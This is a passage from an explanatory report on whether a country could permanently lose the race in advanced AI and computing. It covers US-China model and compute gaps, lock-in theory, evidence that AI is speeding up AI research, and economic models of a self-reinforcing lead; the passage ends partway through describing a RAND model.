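# Whether a Nation Can Recover from Losing a Race in Advanced Computing

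## What it would mean to lose a computing race for good

Governments and companies are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), the chips and data centres it runs on, and machines that could break the codes protecting digital communication. The United States and China are the main competitors. American officials and the heads of several AI companies have argued that their country must not lose. Some go further and argue that the first country to reach a breakthrough could gain a lead no rival would ever close. Governments act on this claim when they restrict the sale of chips or put speed ahead of caution in developing AI.

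In any one technology, the leader is the country or bloc that is ahead, and a follower is one that is trying to catch up. A leader usually has a first-mover advantage, meaning a head start in capability, use or infrastructure. These advantages often fade, but people disagree about whether one in advanced computing might last.

### What counts as a breakthrough

In the simplest case, one nation has an AI system that is much better than any rival's and can do the work of many scientists, programmers or military planners. A more dramatic case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces a better generation of AI, which then does the research even faster.

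Other breakthroughs could expose encrypted information. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a useful amount of time, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. A large enough quantum computer, which uses the physics of very small systems to speed up certain calculations, could solve some of these problems. A better mathematical method could do the same on ordinary computers.

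A lead in AI would differ from a lead in code-breaking. Better AI is useful in nearly every field, and rivals can see what it does, buy access to it and try to copy it. A code-breaking method has narrower uses and works best while nobody else knows about it. It stops yielding new secrets once its targets change their codes.

### From chips to models

AI depends on a chain of industries. Firms such as Nvidia design specialised chips. Very few factories, chiefly TSMC's in Taiwan, can make the most advanced ones, and these factories need lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, sells. Operators install the chips by the tens or hundreds of thousands in data centres, the largest of which draw as much electricity as a city. People in the field call these chips and the power to run them compute.

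AI companies use computing power to run experiments, train models and serve customers. During training, software adjusts billions of numerical settings in a model until the model performs well. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Customers pay to use them, and the companies use that revenue to buy more chips and hire more researchers.

Dan Wang, who writes on China's technology, describes this loop in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. He writes that American labs earn far more than Chinese ones and attract engineers, many of them from China, with higher salaries and better access to compute. As of December 2026, the United States leads. Wang wrote in November that its frontier labs were six to nine months ahead of China's and that it had roughly seven times as much compute.

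A lab's compute limits what it can do but doesn't determine it exactly. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that Chinese labs were making up for scarce chips by using them more efficiently. American agencies gave a different explanation, accusing six Chinese companies of training their models on American ones.

### Three kinds of loss

The mildest way to lose is to reach the same capability months or years after the winner and suffer whatever harm the delay causes. The Soviet Union lost the race for the atomic bomb in this way, testing its first one in 1949, four years after the United States.

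A country can also fall behind for decades. Its firms miss a generation of profits and its government depends on foreign suppliers, but the country can still catch up, perhaps through a change in policy or technology. In the worst case, a country loses the ability to catch up, and the gap persists or widens whatever it tries.

Talk of a "race" blurs these together. Sam Roggeveen, who directs the Lowy Institute's international security programme, objects in *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* that the metaphor implies a finish line and a winner with a decisive edge. He grants that the race for the bomb mattered in the Second World War, which would have gone differently had Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union built it first. He is less sure that coming second, third or fourth mattered as much in the Cold War. On this view, how much losing matters depends partly on whether the rivals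 are at war with each other at the time.

A claim that a loss is unrecoverable also needs to specify whether the state would lose its sovereignty, its security or its income, because it can lose one of these and keep the others.

Sovereignty is the power to set laws and foreign policy without another state's permission. Most countries make neither advanced chips nor frontier models, so in one sense they have already lost the race, yet they remain sovereign. But a supplier that can cut off their access has leverage over them, and that leverage grows as hospitals, banks and armies come to rely on these technologies. For a small country, this dependence is a more realistic worry than failing to finish first.

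Security is the ability to deter attack and keep secrets. Income is the easiest of the three to misunderstand, because a country can fall steadily behind and still grow richer. If the leader's economy grows by 6 per cent a year and the follower's by 3 per cent, after 24 years the leader's has roughly quadrupled and the follower's has doubled. The follower's people are about twice as well off, although its economy is only half as large relative to the leader's as it was at the start.

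How much a lead matters also depends on the period considered. In a military crisis, a six-month lead is enough if the leader can use it within six months, but it is worth little if the armed forces need five years to turn a new model into working weapons. Losses of income build up over decades. The research organisation RAND includes a time limit in its definition of "decisive economic advantage", which applies when economic feedback widens a lead until no feasible policy of the follower can restore balance on relevant timescales.

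### How the claim took shape

The vocabulary for this kind of loss comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom asked whether one AI project could get far enough ahead of all others to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", defined as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

This is a very high bar, and it changes over time. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that technology that could have been used to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough to do so today. It also notes that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, since the dominant power may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

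Early readers argued over how fast AI would have to improve to bring a decisive advantage. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability could bring one, especially if they surprised most of the world. Short of that, he saw little reason to think AI exceptional. Another participant objected that it was too strict to require roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity for a team with a billion-dollar budget to outcompete everyone else. Christiano answered that even such a rise would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output.

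States start from a much larger base. A country with a quarter of the world's output, roughly the American share, would equal all the others combined if it tripled its production while theirs stood still. Tripling would still be an enormous change, but far smaller than a 10,000-fold increase.

Over the following decade, the idea moved from AI projects to nations. Mateusz traced this change in early 2025 for the research group Convergence Analysis. Company heads had talked for years about beating China, often in terms that fit ordinary economic competition. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, wrote of a "decisive economic and military advantage", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote of "robust military superiority" for a coalition of democracies. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, then called for a "Manhattan Project-like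 program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all kinds of mental work.

The commission cited no evidence that China's government was seeking the same thing for the same purpose. Mateusz found that the Chinese Communist Party had taken no clear position on the matter and seemed mostly interested in particular applications of AI.

By 2025 the US government had officially adopted the language of dominance. In the epigraph to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Donald Trump called it a national security imperative to hold "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Companies welcomed the plan. In *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration's collection of endorsements, Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, praised the plan's mission to "win the AI race".

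The strongest statements came in September 2026. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that if China were "to pull away from us on AI, then nothing else would matter", and that there would be "no day after tomorrow". Sina Finance's *美财长急了* (2026) reported that he also said even a $1.5 trillion defence budget and a missile shield would not protect the United States. A week later, IANS's *US cannot lose AI race to China* (2026) reported a similar warning from Attorney General Todd Blanche.

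Bessent described the third kind of loss but did not explain how it would happen. Analysts cited by Sina Finance took his warning as a response to Americans who oppose new data centres, and Trump had aimed similar warnings at the same opponents. Bessent's warning did not rule out dealing with China. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that in November he announced that the two presidents would advance a dialogue on "superintelligence" and that their governments had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents.

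### Lock-in

The best-developed theory of how an early lead can become permanent comes from economics, where W. Brian Arthur did the most to develop it. In most textbook markets, success brings diminishing returns. Arthur's *Increasing Returns* gives the example of Norwegian hydropower. As the good sites run out, the next dam costs more, so oil keeps a share of the market. In other markets, an advantage brings further advantage. A social network with more users is more useful, so it attracts still more.

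*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models this. Customers arrive one at a time in random order and choose between two technologies, A and B. Some naturally prefer A and others B, and each technology becomes more valuable with every customer who adopts it.

Suppose customers choose between technologies A and B. A customer's natural preference is worth 10 points, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 point to its value. While the two technologies are within 10 adopters of each other, everyone picks the one they naturally prefer. If chance puts B more than 10 adopters ahead, even a customer who prefers A does better with B. Every newcomer then picks B, so its lead can only grow. In general, the tipping point is a lead of *d*/*r* adopters, where *d* is the strength of the preference and *r* is the gain from each adopter, so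 when increasing returns are stronger, a smaller lead is enough to lock in the winner.

Arthur called the result lock-in. Nobody can predict the winner from ordinary facts about supply and demand. The better technology does not always win, and standard taxes or subsidies may not dislodge the winner. IIASA, the Austrian research institute where Arthur developed the idea, illustrates it with the QWERTY keyboard and VHS videotape, which beat a technically better rival.

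American policy relies on similar reasoning. On the *AI Action Plan* website, the administration predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap the economic and security benefits, so it aims to spread American models and hardware abroad.

The theory fits nations less well than products, though. The customers in Arthur's theory only choose between technologies, while a government can subsidise its own, ban the foreign one or copy it. A locked-in market share is also not the same as power over another state. And being first doesn't guarantee winning, even in Arthur's own examples, where Facebook beat Myspace and Google beat Yahoo and AltaVista despite starting later.

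### What the strong claim requires

For a lost race to be unrecoverable, four things have to be true.

1. **The lead is large.** What counts is the difference in what the two sides can do, and a lag in months is only a rough guide to it. If AI made research ten times faster, a six-month lag would contain as much progress as five years at the old pace. Comparisons of models, chips and investment test this premise.

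2. **The lead grows or persists.** Recursive self-improvement or the loop from revenue to chips might widen it, or the leader might hold the follower back. Katja Grace, who ran the 2014 reading group, raised a difficulty: until a project's AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of the improvement comes from the outside world, which suggests that the outside world is advancing at a similar speed. Evidence on economic feedback tests this premise, as does the history of earlier races. Export controls and alliances are attempts to make it true.

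3. **The lead converts into power over others.** Being much stronger has often not been enough. Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and the people of North Sentinel Island, who have driven off visitors from industrial societies with Stone Age weapons. The last case is weak evidence, because nobody has much to gain by subduing the island. Military analysis tests this premise for AI, and the study of what a code-breaker could read or forge tests it for cryptography.

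4. **The loser cannot respond in time.** A follower might catch up, buy or steal the technology, find allies, or deter the leader with weapons it already has. Wang argued in a 2025 letter, which Roggeveen quotes, that Chinese labs are probably well placed to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence, and that unless the advantage is decisive immediately, the United States may be no more able to keep a monopoly than it was with the bomb. Earlier recoveries and the routes now open to followers test this premise.

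The choice between racing, deterring and agreeing depends on all four premises. Someone who gives each a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole claim about 24 per cent. The first and last premises are linked by the speed of progress, because an abrupt jump in capability would make the lead large and leave the follower little time to react.

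## Measuring how far behind a country is and whether the gap is growing

The United States leads China in AI models and computing power, while China leads in electricity generation and industrial robots. How far behind a country is therefore depends on the measure, and the right measure depends on which harm its government fears. A government that fears an attack on its networks should compare the best models on each side. One that fears falling incomes should look at how widely firms use AI, because a model adds little to an economy until people use it.

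### Months between comparable models

Analysts usually measure the gap between countries in time. They score models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and count the months since the leader first reached the follower's current score.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model released in December 2025, scores 144.6. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scores 146.8, so DeepSeek was about seven and a half months behind. Since 2023 the Chinese lag has averaged seven months, ranging from 4 to 14.

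These figures have wide margins of error. Epoch's score for DeepSeek-V3.2 could be about three points too high or too low. American scores rose from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, or about one and a half points a month. At that rate, a three-point error would change the estimated gap by about two months.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, uses item response theory, a method from exam scoring. The method works out the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, from the record of which models solved which tasks. In April 2026, CAISI put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

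DeepSeek had claimed a lag of only two months. According to Live in the Future, DeepSeek picked the benchmarks for its own report, while CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included two that developers would have found hard to train on. CAISI's figure therefore deserves more weight, though CAISI is an agency of one of the two competing countries.

### Why percentages mislead

News reports often give the gap as a percentage difference in performance. In April Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 per cent, citing Stanford University's AI Index. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cited the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the gap at 6 per cent in June, 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent, "the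 lowest on record", although Stanford's figure had been lower. These figures evidently come from different measures and do not form a single trend.

A gap expressed as a percentage also depends on how hard the tests are. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared a model from the Beijing company Z.ai with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On problems from a high-school mathematics contest, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and Mythos Preview 99.5. On graduate-level science questions, they scored 91.4 and 92.9. The gap was much wider on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, where GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Mythos Preview 80.1, and on a test of building attacks from known software flaws, where they scored 21.4 and 57.2.

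The average gap is about one point on the first two tests and 37 points on the other two. A test can't show which model is better once both can solve nearly everything in it. Measuring the lag in months reduces this problem, provided some of the tests are still hard for the leader.

### The narrowing of summer 2026

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that it could match models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out long tasks. CAISI rated it lower, finding it similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which makes a lag of six months. In cyber ability, CAISI found it similar to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a lag of four months. On CAISI's private software test, GLM-5.2 did significantly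 worse than even Opus 4.6.

A month later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and Alibaba also released a new model. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks for the first time. Moonshot's own results supported this. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to the count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

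Government testers again found a larger gap, at least in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American institutes, found Kimi K3 "significantly below" the newest frontier models. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent on the attack-building test, compared with an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. The test's hardest goal is to make the target run any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 achieved this in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models achieved it in 20.

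The gap still narrowed on some measures. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the British institute had found that the gap in cyber ability between open-weight and closed models shrank during the year. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this suggests that China's lag had fallen below its earlier average of seven months. The gap between open and closed models doesn't match China's lag exactly, though, because some Chinese models are closed and some open-weight ones come from other countries.

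By late November the estimates had risen again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the lag at up to nine months and pointed to export controls, China's still-maturing chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Dan Wang's estimate that month was similar. In these estimates China is still behind, but its lag has risen and fallen since 2023 without lasting growth.

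### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these comparisons date models from their release, and American companies tend to wait longer before releasing theirs. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of a later Z.ai model, estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. It says the American companies very likely have far better models in-house than Z.ai or Moonshot.

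Suppose an American lab finishes a model in January and releases it in May. A Chinese lab finishes an equally good one in August and releases it immediately. The releases are three months apart, but the Chinese lab reached that level seven months after the American one. If the American lab then holds back its next model for a year, the gap between releases could disappear even though the real gap has not changed.

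The public gap is the right measure for a customer choosing between products. It's a poor guide for a government that wants to know who could use AI in an attack or to speed up research, because a lab can do both with a model it never sells.

### Compute, chips, use and electricity

A country's share of the world's compute indicates what it could build next. Analysts estimate how many AI chips each maker has sold, multiply by each type's performance, and divide the total among countries. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, wrote in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that American companies controlled about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10 per cent. This seven-to-one ratio matches Wang's November estimate.

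Counts like these can miss smuggled chips. They also depend on whether compute that a Chinese firm rents in Malaysia is counted as Chinese or Malaysian. A total doesn't show how much compute goes to training and research and how much to serving customers. The two countries' models are much closer in capability than the countries are in compute, which suggests that extra chips bring diminishing gains or that Chinese labs get more out of each chip.

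The generation of chips a country can manufacture shows how much it depends on others. Manufacturers label each generation in nanometres, and a smaller number generally means more transistors in the same area and less power per calculation. The label doesn't show how many chips a factory makes or how many are defective. It is also awkward for comparing the United States with China, because American companies get their best chips from Taiwan. A country with older chips can join more of them together, but this uses more electricity. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, reports that the Chinese food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. Within weeks, the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

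Marketplace figures like this one are one way to measure use, but they overrepresent cheap models and leave out companies that run AI on their own machines. Surveys that ask firms whether they use AI don't measure how much they use it, since a bank that has automated half its paperwork and a shop with one chatbot both answer yes. Gul describes China as more concerned than the United States with practical applications and with spreading AI through its economy. If it succeeds, China could gain more income from AI than the United States, even with slightly worse models.

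The simplest measure of energy is total electricity generation, and China generates more than twice as much as the United States. But a data centre needs a grid connection in a particular place, so a better measure would be the power that new sites can obtain within a year or two. Spare electricity can partly make up for inefficient chips, but not for having too few of them.

### From months to capability

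If a capability doubles every *D* months and the follower is *L* months behind, the leader has 2^(*L*/*D*) times as much of it. The table shows this ratio for lags that analysts reported in 2026. Where they reported a lag of "weeks" in July, the table uses one month.

| Lag | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
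| 4 months | 1.6 | 2.2 | 4 |
| 7 months | 2.2 | 4 | 11 |
| 9 months | 2.8 | 5.9 | 23 |

The formula needs a measure that can keep doubling, such as the length of a task, because a test score can't double once it has passed 50 per cent. METR, a non-profit in California that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's estimate of the time horizon's doubling time fell from seven months to about three and a half when it was based only on models from 2024 and 2025. If the follower is seven months behind, its models can handle tasks half as long as the leader's at the old pace, and about a quarter as long at the new one.

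So the gap can grow even when the lag stays the same. If the doubling time halved, the ratio between leader and follower would be squared, and a lead of 2.2 times would become one of about five. The follower would have to halve its lag to keep the ratio the same.

The ratio still measures only capability. A model that can handle tasks four times as long doesn't make an army four times as strong, and it might make no difference to a job the follower's model can already do.

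### How gradual progress could bring a decisive lead

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, argues that one AI project might get far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI improves gradually and many projects advance together. People who doubt that anyone could gain such an advantage often argue that AI will develop this way. Kokotajlo accepted their picture of the future, in which AI is like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

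He began with military history, noting that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. He thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. Nobody conquered the world this way because the great powers were never 30 years apart. But at 10 times the speed, 30 years of progress takes three years, and at 100 times it takes less than four months. The formula gives the same result, because dividing both the lag and the doubling time by ten leaves their ratio unchanged.

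Leads of that length are common in technology. Kokotajlo thought a project might keep one by hoarding its discoveries, since spying and leaks would not speed up as much as research did. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. But a project that hoards everything also gives up income it may need to buy chips and electricity from a fast-growing economy.

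Kokotajlo himself later found a bigger flaw, which was that he had confused a lead in discoveries with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, if each project relies on its own discoveries, the leader's lead in discoveries grows while its lead in time stays the same. If most of the leader's new ideas come from public research, that research also helps the follower, and the lead in time can shrink. For example, if a rival would need a year to rediscover the leader's secret ideas, and everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the rival needs only about five weeks.

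He still thought a decisive lead was plausible, but the correction makes it important to track where faster progress comes from and whether it spreads. It helps the leader most when it comes from the leader's own labs and stays there. The present American lead of perhaps four to nine months is already within Kokotajlo's range of 0.3 to three years, but the general speed-up of technology that would make such a lead decisive has not happened yet.

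### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The best public evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic, published in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

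METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the speed-up was 1.9 times. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

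*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck for the coming year and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the result. Much of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to messier work.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that could help its rivals move faster. Kokotajlo's argument depends on this kind of hoarding.

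Anthropic was also more cautious in public than in private. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version of that August report.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. That threshold requires progress at twice the earlier rate, with automation as a plausible cause. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her conclusion depends mostly on that condition, and one doubling doesn't show that a second will follow, or that it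 will come sooner.

The main reply is that ideas are worth little until someone tests them, and testing takes compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Research compute here means the chips that run experiments, not those that train the finished product. If research compute stays fixed, AI has to multiply the effective amount of labour by about 3.5 to double the pace of progress. If the company also doubles its research compute, doubling effective labour is enough. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for them, and that accounting for this extra compute cuts AI's share of Anthropic's speed-up to less than half.

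This makes runaway self-improvement less likely, since chips take longer to make than copies of software. But it does not help a follower that is short of chips. In the same model, a country with as much research labour as the leader but a seventh of the research compute would advance at about 42 per cent of the leader's pace, so its lag would grow by seven months every year.

China's lag has not grown like that. The compute ratio may have been smaller in some years, and compute may matter less than the model assumes. Chinese labs have probably also made up much of the difference with published research, efficient methods and distillation. How much longer they can do so depends partly on how much American labs keep to themselves. METR's study covers one American company, so it doesn't show whether Chinese labs are speeding up too.

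### Several races at once

Kahl doubts there will be a single winner. In *The Myth of the AI Race* he divides the competition into several contests: building the most advanced models, controlling chips and data centres, setting the technologies and standards that the rest of the world uses, and putting AI into robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. A country that leads in one does not automatically lead in the others.

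Kahl judged that the United States had a clear advantage in compute and a narrower one in models. He thought the best American and Chinese models already differed only marginally at drafting text, translating and writing routine code. China could gain ground by spreading cheaper models abroad and building AI into machines. Kahl thought the Trump administration made this more likely when it decided in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China. He considered the most plausible outcome to be a lasting division in which each country leads in different areas.

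Gul counts three American companies at the frontier but dozens in China that build competitive models, often with different strengths. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes one of the best video generators, for example. If one or two of these companies fail, China still has the others. But when chips are scarce, this arrangement may divide them among many projects, even though a single frontier model needs a great many.

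Kahl's argument, made in January 2026 before METR's study, depends on the contests staying separate. AI that does research could link them by helping its owner design better chips and robots as well as better models. Even then, the owner would have to build the factories, and China already has many. A split result is therefore the better forecast while physical production remains slow, but it becomes less likely if one country's AI can speed up production as well as research.

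## Testing whether an early lead would feed on itself economically

If two economies both grow by 3 per cent a year, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. For that ratio to increase by itself, the leader has to grow faster because it is ahead. AI might make this possible. A country can use its output to buy more machines, but it can't quickly produce more workers. If AI and robots could do every kind of work, the country could also use its output to buy more labour, which would produce more output.

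### Growth that speeds up

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) follows this loop to its end. Its author, Tom Davidson, calls the essay speculative. He argues that the loop would make growth superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself would keep rising, and he illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is the economy's initial size and Y(t) is its size after *t* years. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times the economy's current size, so bigger economies grow faster.

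Suppose the world consists of two blocs that don't trade or share technology. One starts at 60 and the other at 40, and *k* is 0.0005. The larger bloc initially grows at 3 per cent a year and the smaller at 2 per cent.

| Year | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

By year 30 the larger bloc is growing at 30 per cent a year and the smaller at 5 per cent. Four months after year 33, the formula gives the larger bloc infinite output. That is impossible, so its growth must at some point run into physical limits.

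The smaller bloc follows the same curve 16 years and 8 months behind the leader, reaching 600 just before year 47. The lag in time stays constant while the difference in size grows. If the leader stopped growing at the limits of technology, the smaller bloc would reach those limits about 17 years later, unless the leader prevented it.

Davidson accepts that such a lead could be temporary, and he suggests how a country might make it permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, and the rest can be captured only in space. A country with 90 per cent of world output might claim 90 per cent of the solar system's resources, and it would keep that share after other countries caught up technologically. This would require a space industry that does not yet exist.

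Davidson also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much. The theoretical work on full automation mostly shows what would follow if it happened. In a review of this work, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating all production, so that machines can build more machines, would raise growth dramatically. Automating research alone might not do so, but Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, found that adding a little automation elsewhere could be enough. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors made growth rise to infinity within six years.

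### Why the leader needs more than half

The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If larger economies grow faster, the other countries could trade with each other, act as one larger economy and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world. For a small country, this makes the bloc it trades with more important than its own size.

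Davidson thinks the United States could come to produce more than half of world output by leading in AI. He points to Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The American share is already a quarter, so it can't rise eightfold, but the ratio of American output to everyone else's could. If that ratio rose from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would produce about 73 per cent of world output. America and its allies together already produce more than half.

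A bloc of that size still could not make everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows about lithography before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson supposes a sudden break might cut everyone's output by two-thirds. The United States would keep its share of world output, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover in less than two years. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

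This answer assumes that a break would hurt both sides equally. If the United States had 60 per cent of world output, and its output fell to a third of its former level while the rest of the world's fell only to two thirds, the American share would drop to 43 per cent. The side that depends more on the other's machines could lose its majority by cutting itself off.

A bloc may also be hard to form for political reasons. If 51 of 100 equally wealthy people form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may refuse to join. Davidson replies that a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold a bloc together, and that a government can stop part of its own country from breaking away. The point about governments is the most convincing, but it applies only within a single country. At present the American side has more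 than half of world output only as an alliance, whose members do have to worry about who will be excluded next.

### How fast rivals could copy

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that followers can copy the leader. They can adopt technology the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did when they grew much faster than the United States. Even an announcement can help them. When OpenAI presented o1, a model that works through problems at length before answering, it published a graph showing that more computing time brought better results, which Davidson thinks made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train on a model's outputs if the leader sells access to it, and they can take apart any robot they buy.

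Trade would spread the technology further. The leader would have plenty of AI for mental work, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and workers would be abroad. If the United States led, for instance, American AI companies would compete to sell their services to German manufacturers. German factories would build the new robots, which would then build the next generation there. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban some of its own companies' most profitable sales.

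Kokotajlo disagreed in the comments on Davidson's essay, arguing again that leaks, spying and copying would not speed up as much as research. If AI made progress 100 times faster than normal, a copy that took one year to make would be a century of ordinary progress out of date when it was finished. He also expected spying to decline, because once AI did the research, no human researcher would know the important secrets.

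Davidson answered that followers would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying as much as inventing. But Kokotajlo was imagining a leader whose AI was far better than anyone else's. Davidson granted that if AI improved fast enough, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, and that followers might then be too slow to catch up. Still, he expected the burst of software progress to run out, giving followers AI of about the same quality while much of the new industry was still unbuilt. Kokotajlo expected the leader to control more than half of the useful industry by then.

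Their disagreement depends largely on how quickly machines could build more machines. Davidson had estimated that soon after AI matched people at all kinds of work, the stock of machines and buildings would take about a year to double. If a country started with 25 of the world's 100 units of stock and only its stock grew for six months, it would have about 35 units at Davidson's rate, while the rest of the world would still have 75. If its stock doubled every month instead, it would have 1,600. No country's industry has ever grown nearly that fast, so Davidson's slower rate is the safer assumption.

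In his Forethought essay, Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. American companies would resist losing the sales, and many Americans would object to making other democracies poorer. He thinks this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their existing export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the United States might also attempt it. Superexponential growth alone would therefore not keep the follower behind, because the leader would also have to give up trade and restrain its own companies, perhaps for years.

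### RAND's model of a widening gap

Davidson's equation leaves out copying, so it can't show how much copying would be enough to close a gap. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, put both forces into one model. It has a leader and a follower, which can be countries or blocs, and three gaps between them:

- Δx, the gap in technology, meaning how good each side's AI is
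- Δz, the gap in deployment, meaning how much AI each side has put to work in its economy
- Δh, the gap in hardware, meaning the chips, data centres and power available to run AI

Sytsma measures the gaps in natural logarithms. A gap of 0 means the two sides are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. Three equations give the change in each gap per year:

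change in Δx = φ + λx Δx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

change in Δz = ξ + ρ Δx + λz Δz − τ × (the amount by which Δz exceeds Δh, if it does)

change in Δh = ψ + μ Δy + λh Δh

The last equation contains Δy, the gap in income per person. It comes from

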